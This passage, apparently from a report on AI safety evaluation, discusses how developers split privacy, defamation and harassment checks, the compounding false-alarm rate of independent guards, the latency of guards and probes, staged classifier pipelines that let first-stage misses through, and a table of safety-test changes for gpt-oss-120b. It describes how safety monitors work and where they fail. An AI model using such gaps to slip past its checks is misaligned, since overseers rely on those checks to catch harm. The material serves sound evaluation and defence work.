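OpenAI's report includes separate tests for knowledge about people and protection of people. In PersonQA, which is listed under "Hallucinations", the model gets credit for correctly answering questions about publicly available facts about people. The personal-data tests check whether the model complies with forbidden requests, which it should not do.

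A developer can also divide the work by where a harm starts. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, assign 12 risks to four parts of a system: the input, the language model, the surrounding software and the output. They trace privacy leakage to the first three parts, which need different remedies, such as resisting manipulative prompts, training with privacy protection and repairing a faulty tool. A detector that reads only the model's answers would miss a software bug like the one that exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles.

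### What separate checks cost

Every additional check can block a good answer. If four checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 18.5%

If the checks all raised false alarms on the same answers, the total rate would stay at 5%. To keep the total at about 5% when false alarms are independent, the developer would have to reduce each check's rate to 1.3%, usually by raising the threshold for an alarm and missing more harm. A guard with many categories has the same problem, since each category can raise its own false alarms.

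The extra time and computing power needed vary widely by method. In Das and Fioretto's test, Llama Guard 4 added about 0.4 seconds to a six-second answer. A probe added less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so running a separate probe for each harm adds almost no time. Checking each claim with a web search is much slower, and so is using a guard that reasons about long policies. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some of its recent launches.

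Developers can save money by running the checks in stages. For some subjects, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content that a slower reasoning model then reviews. But the reasoning model never reviews the harmful answers that the classifiers miss. If the first stage catches 95% of the harmful answers and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall.

Checking in stages works particularly well for defamation, because a defamatory statement has to be both damaging and false. A guard can pick out accusations against living people from their wording, and a factuality check can then search for evidence on only those. This would let through accurate news about a convicted mayor and avoid web searches for text that accuses no one, such as recipes. For accusations that no source covers, the developer needs a rule, such as declining to repeat them.

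Separate checks can also miss side effects if different teams run them at different times. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to apply written policies, the share of texts on which it got every label right rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. OpenAI also reran its usual chatbot tests on both versions.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 78.2% | 82.2% | Worse |
| Wrong answers on PersonQA | 49.1% | 51.1% | Worse |
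| Safe answers to difficult requests involving personal data | 88.8% | 92.5% | Better |
| Safe answers to difficult requests for threats and harassment | 83.2% | 76.7% | Worse |
| Accuracy on ambiguous questions about social groups (BBQ) | 87% | 93% | Better |

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, and OpenAI advises against using the new version as a chatbot. But if the model were meant to talk to the public, a privacy team that ran only its own test would have approved an update that the harassment team had good reason to stop.
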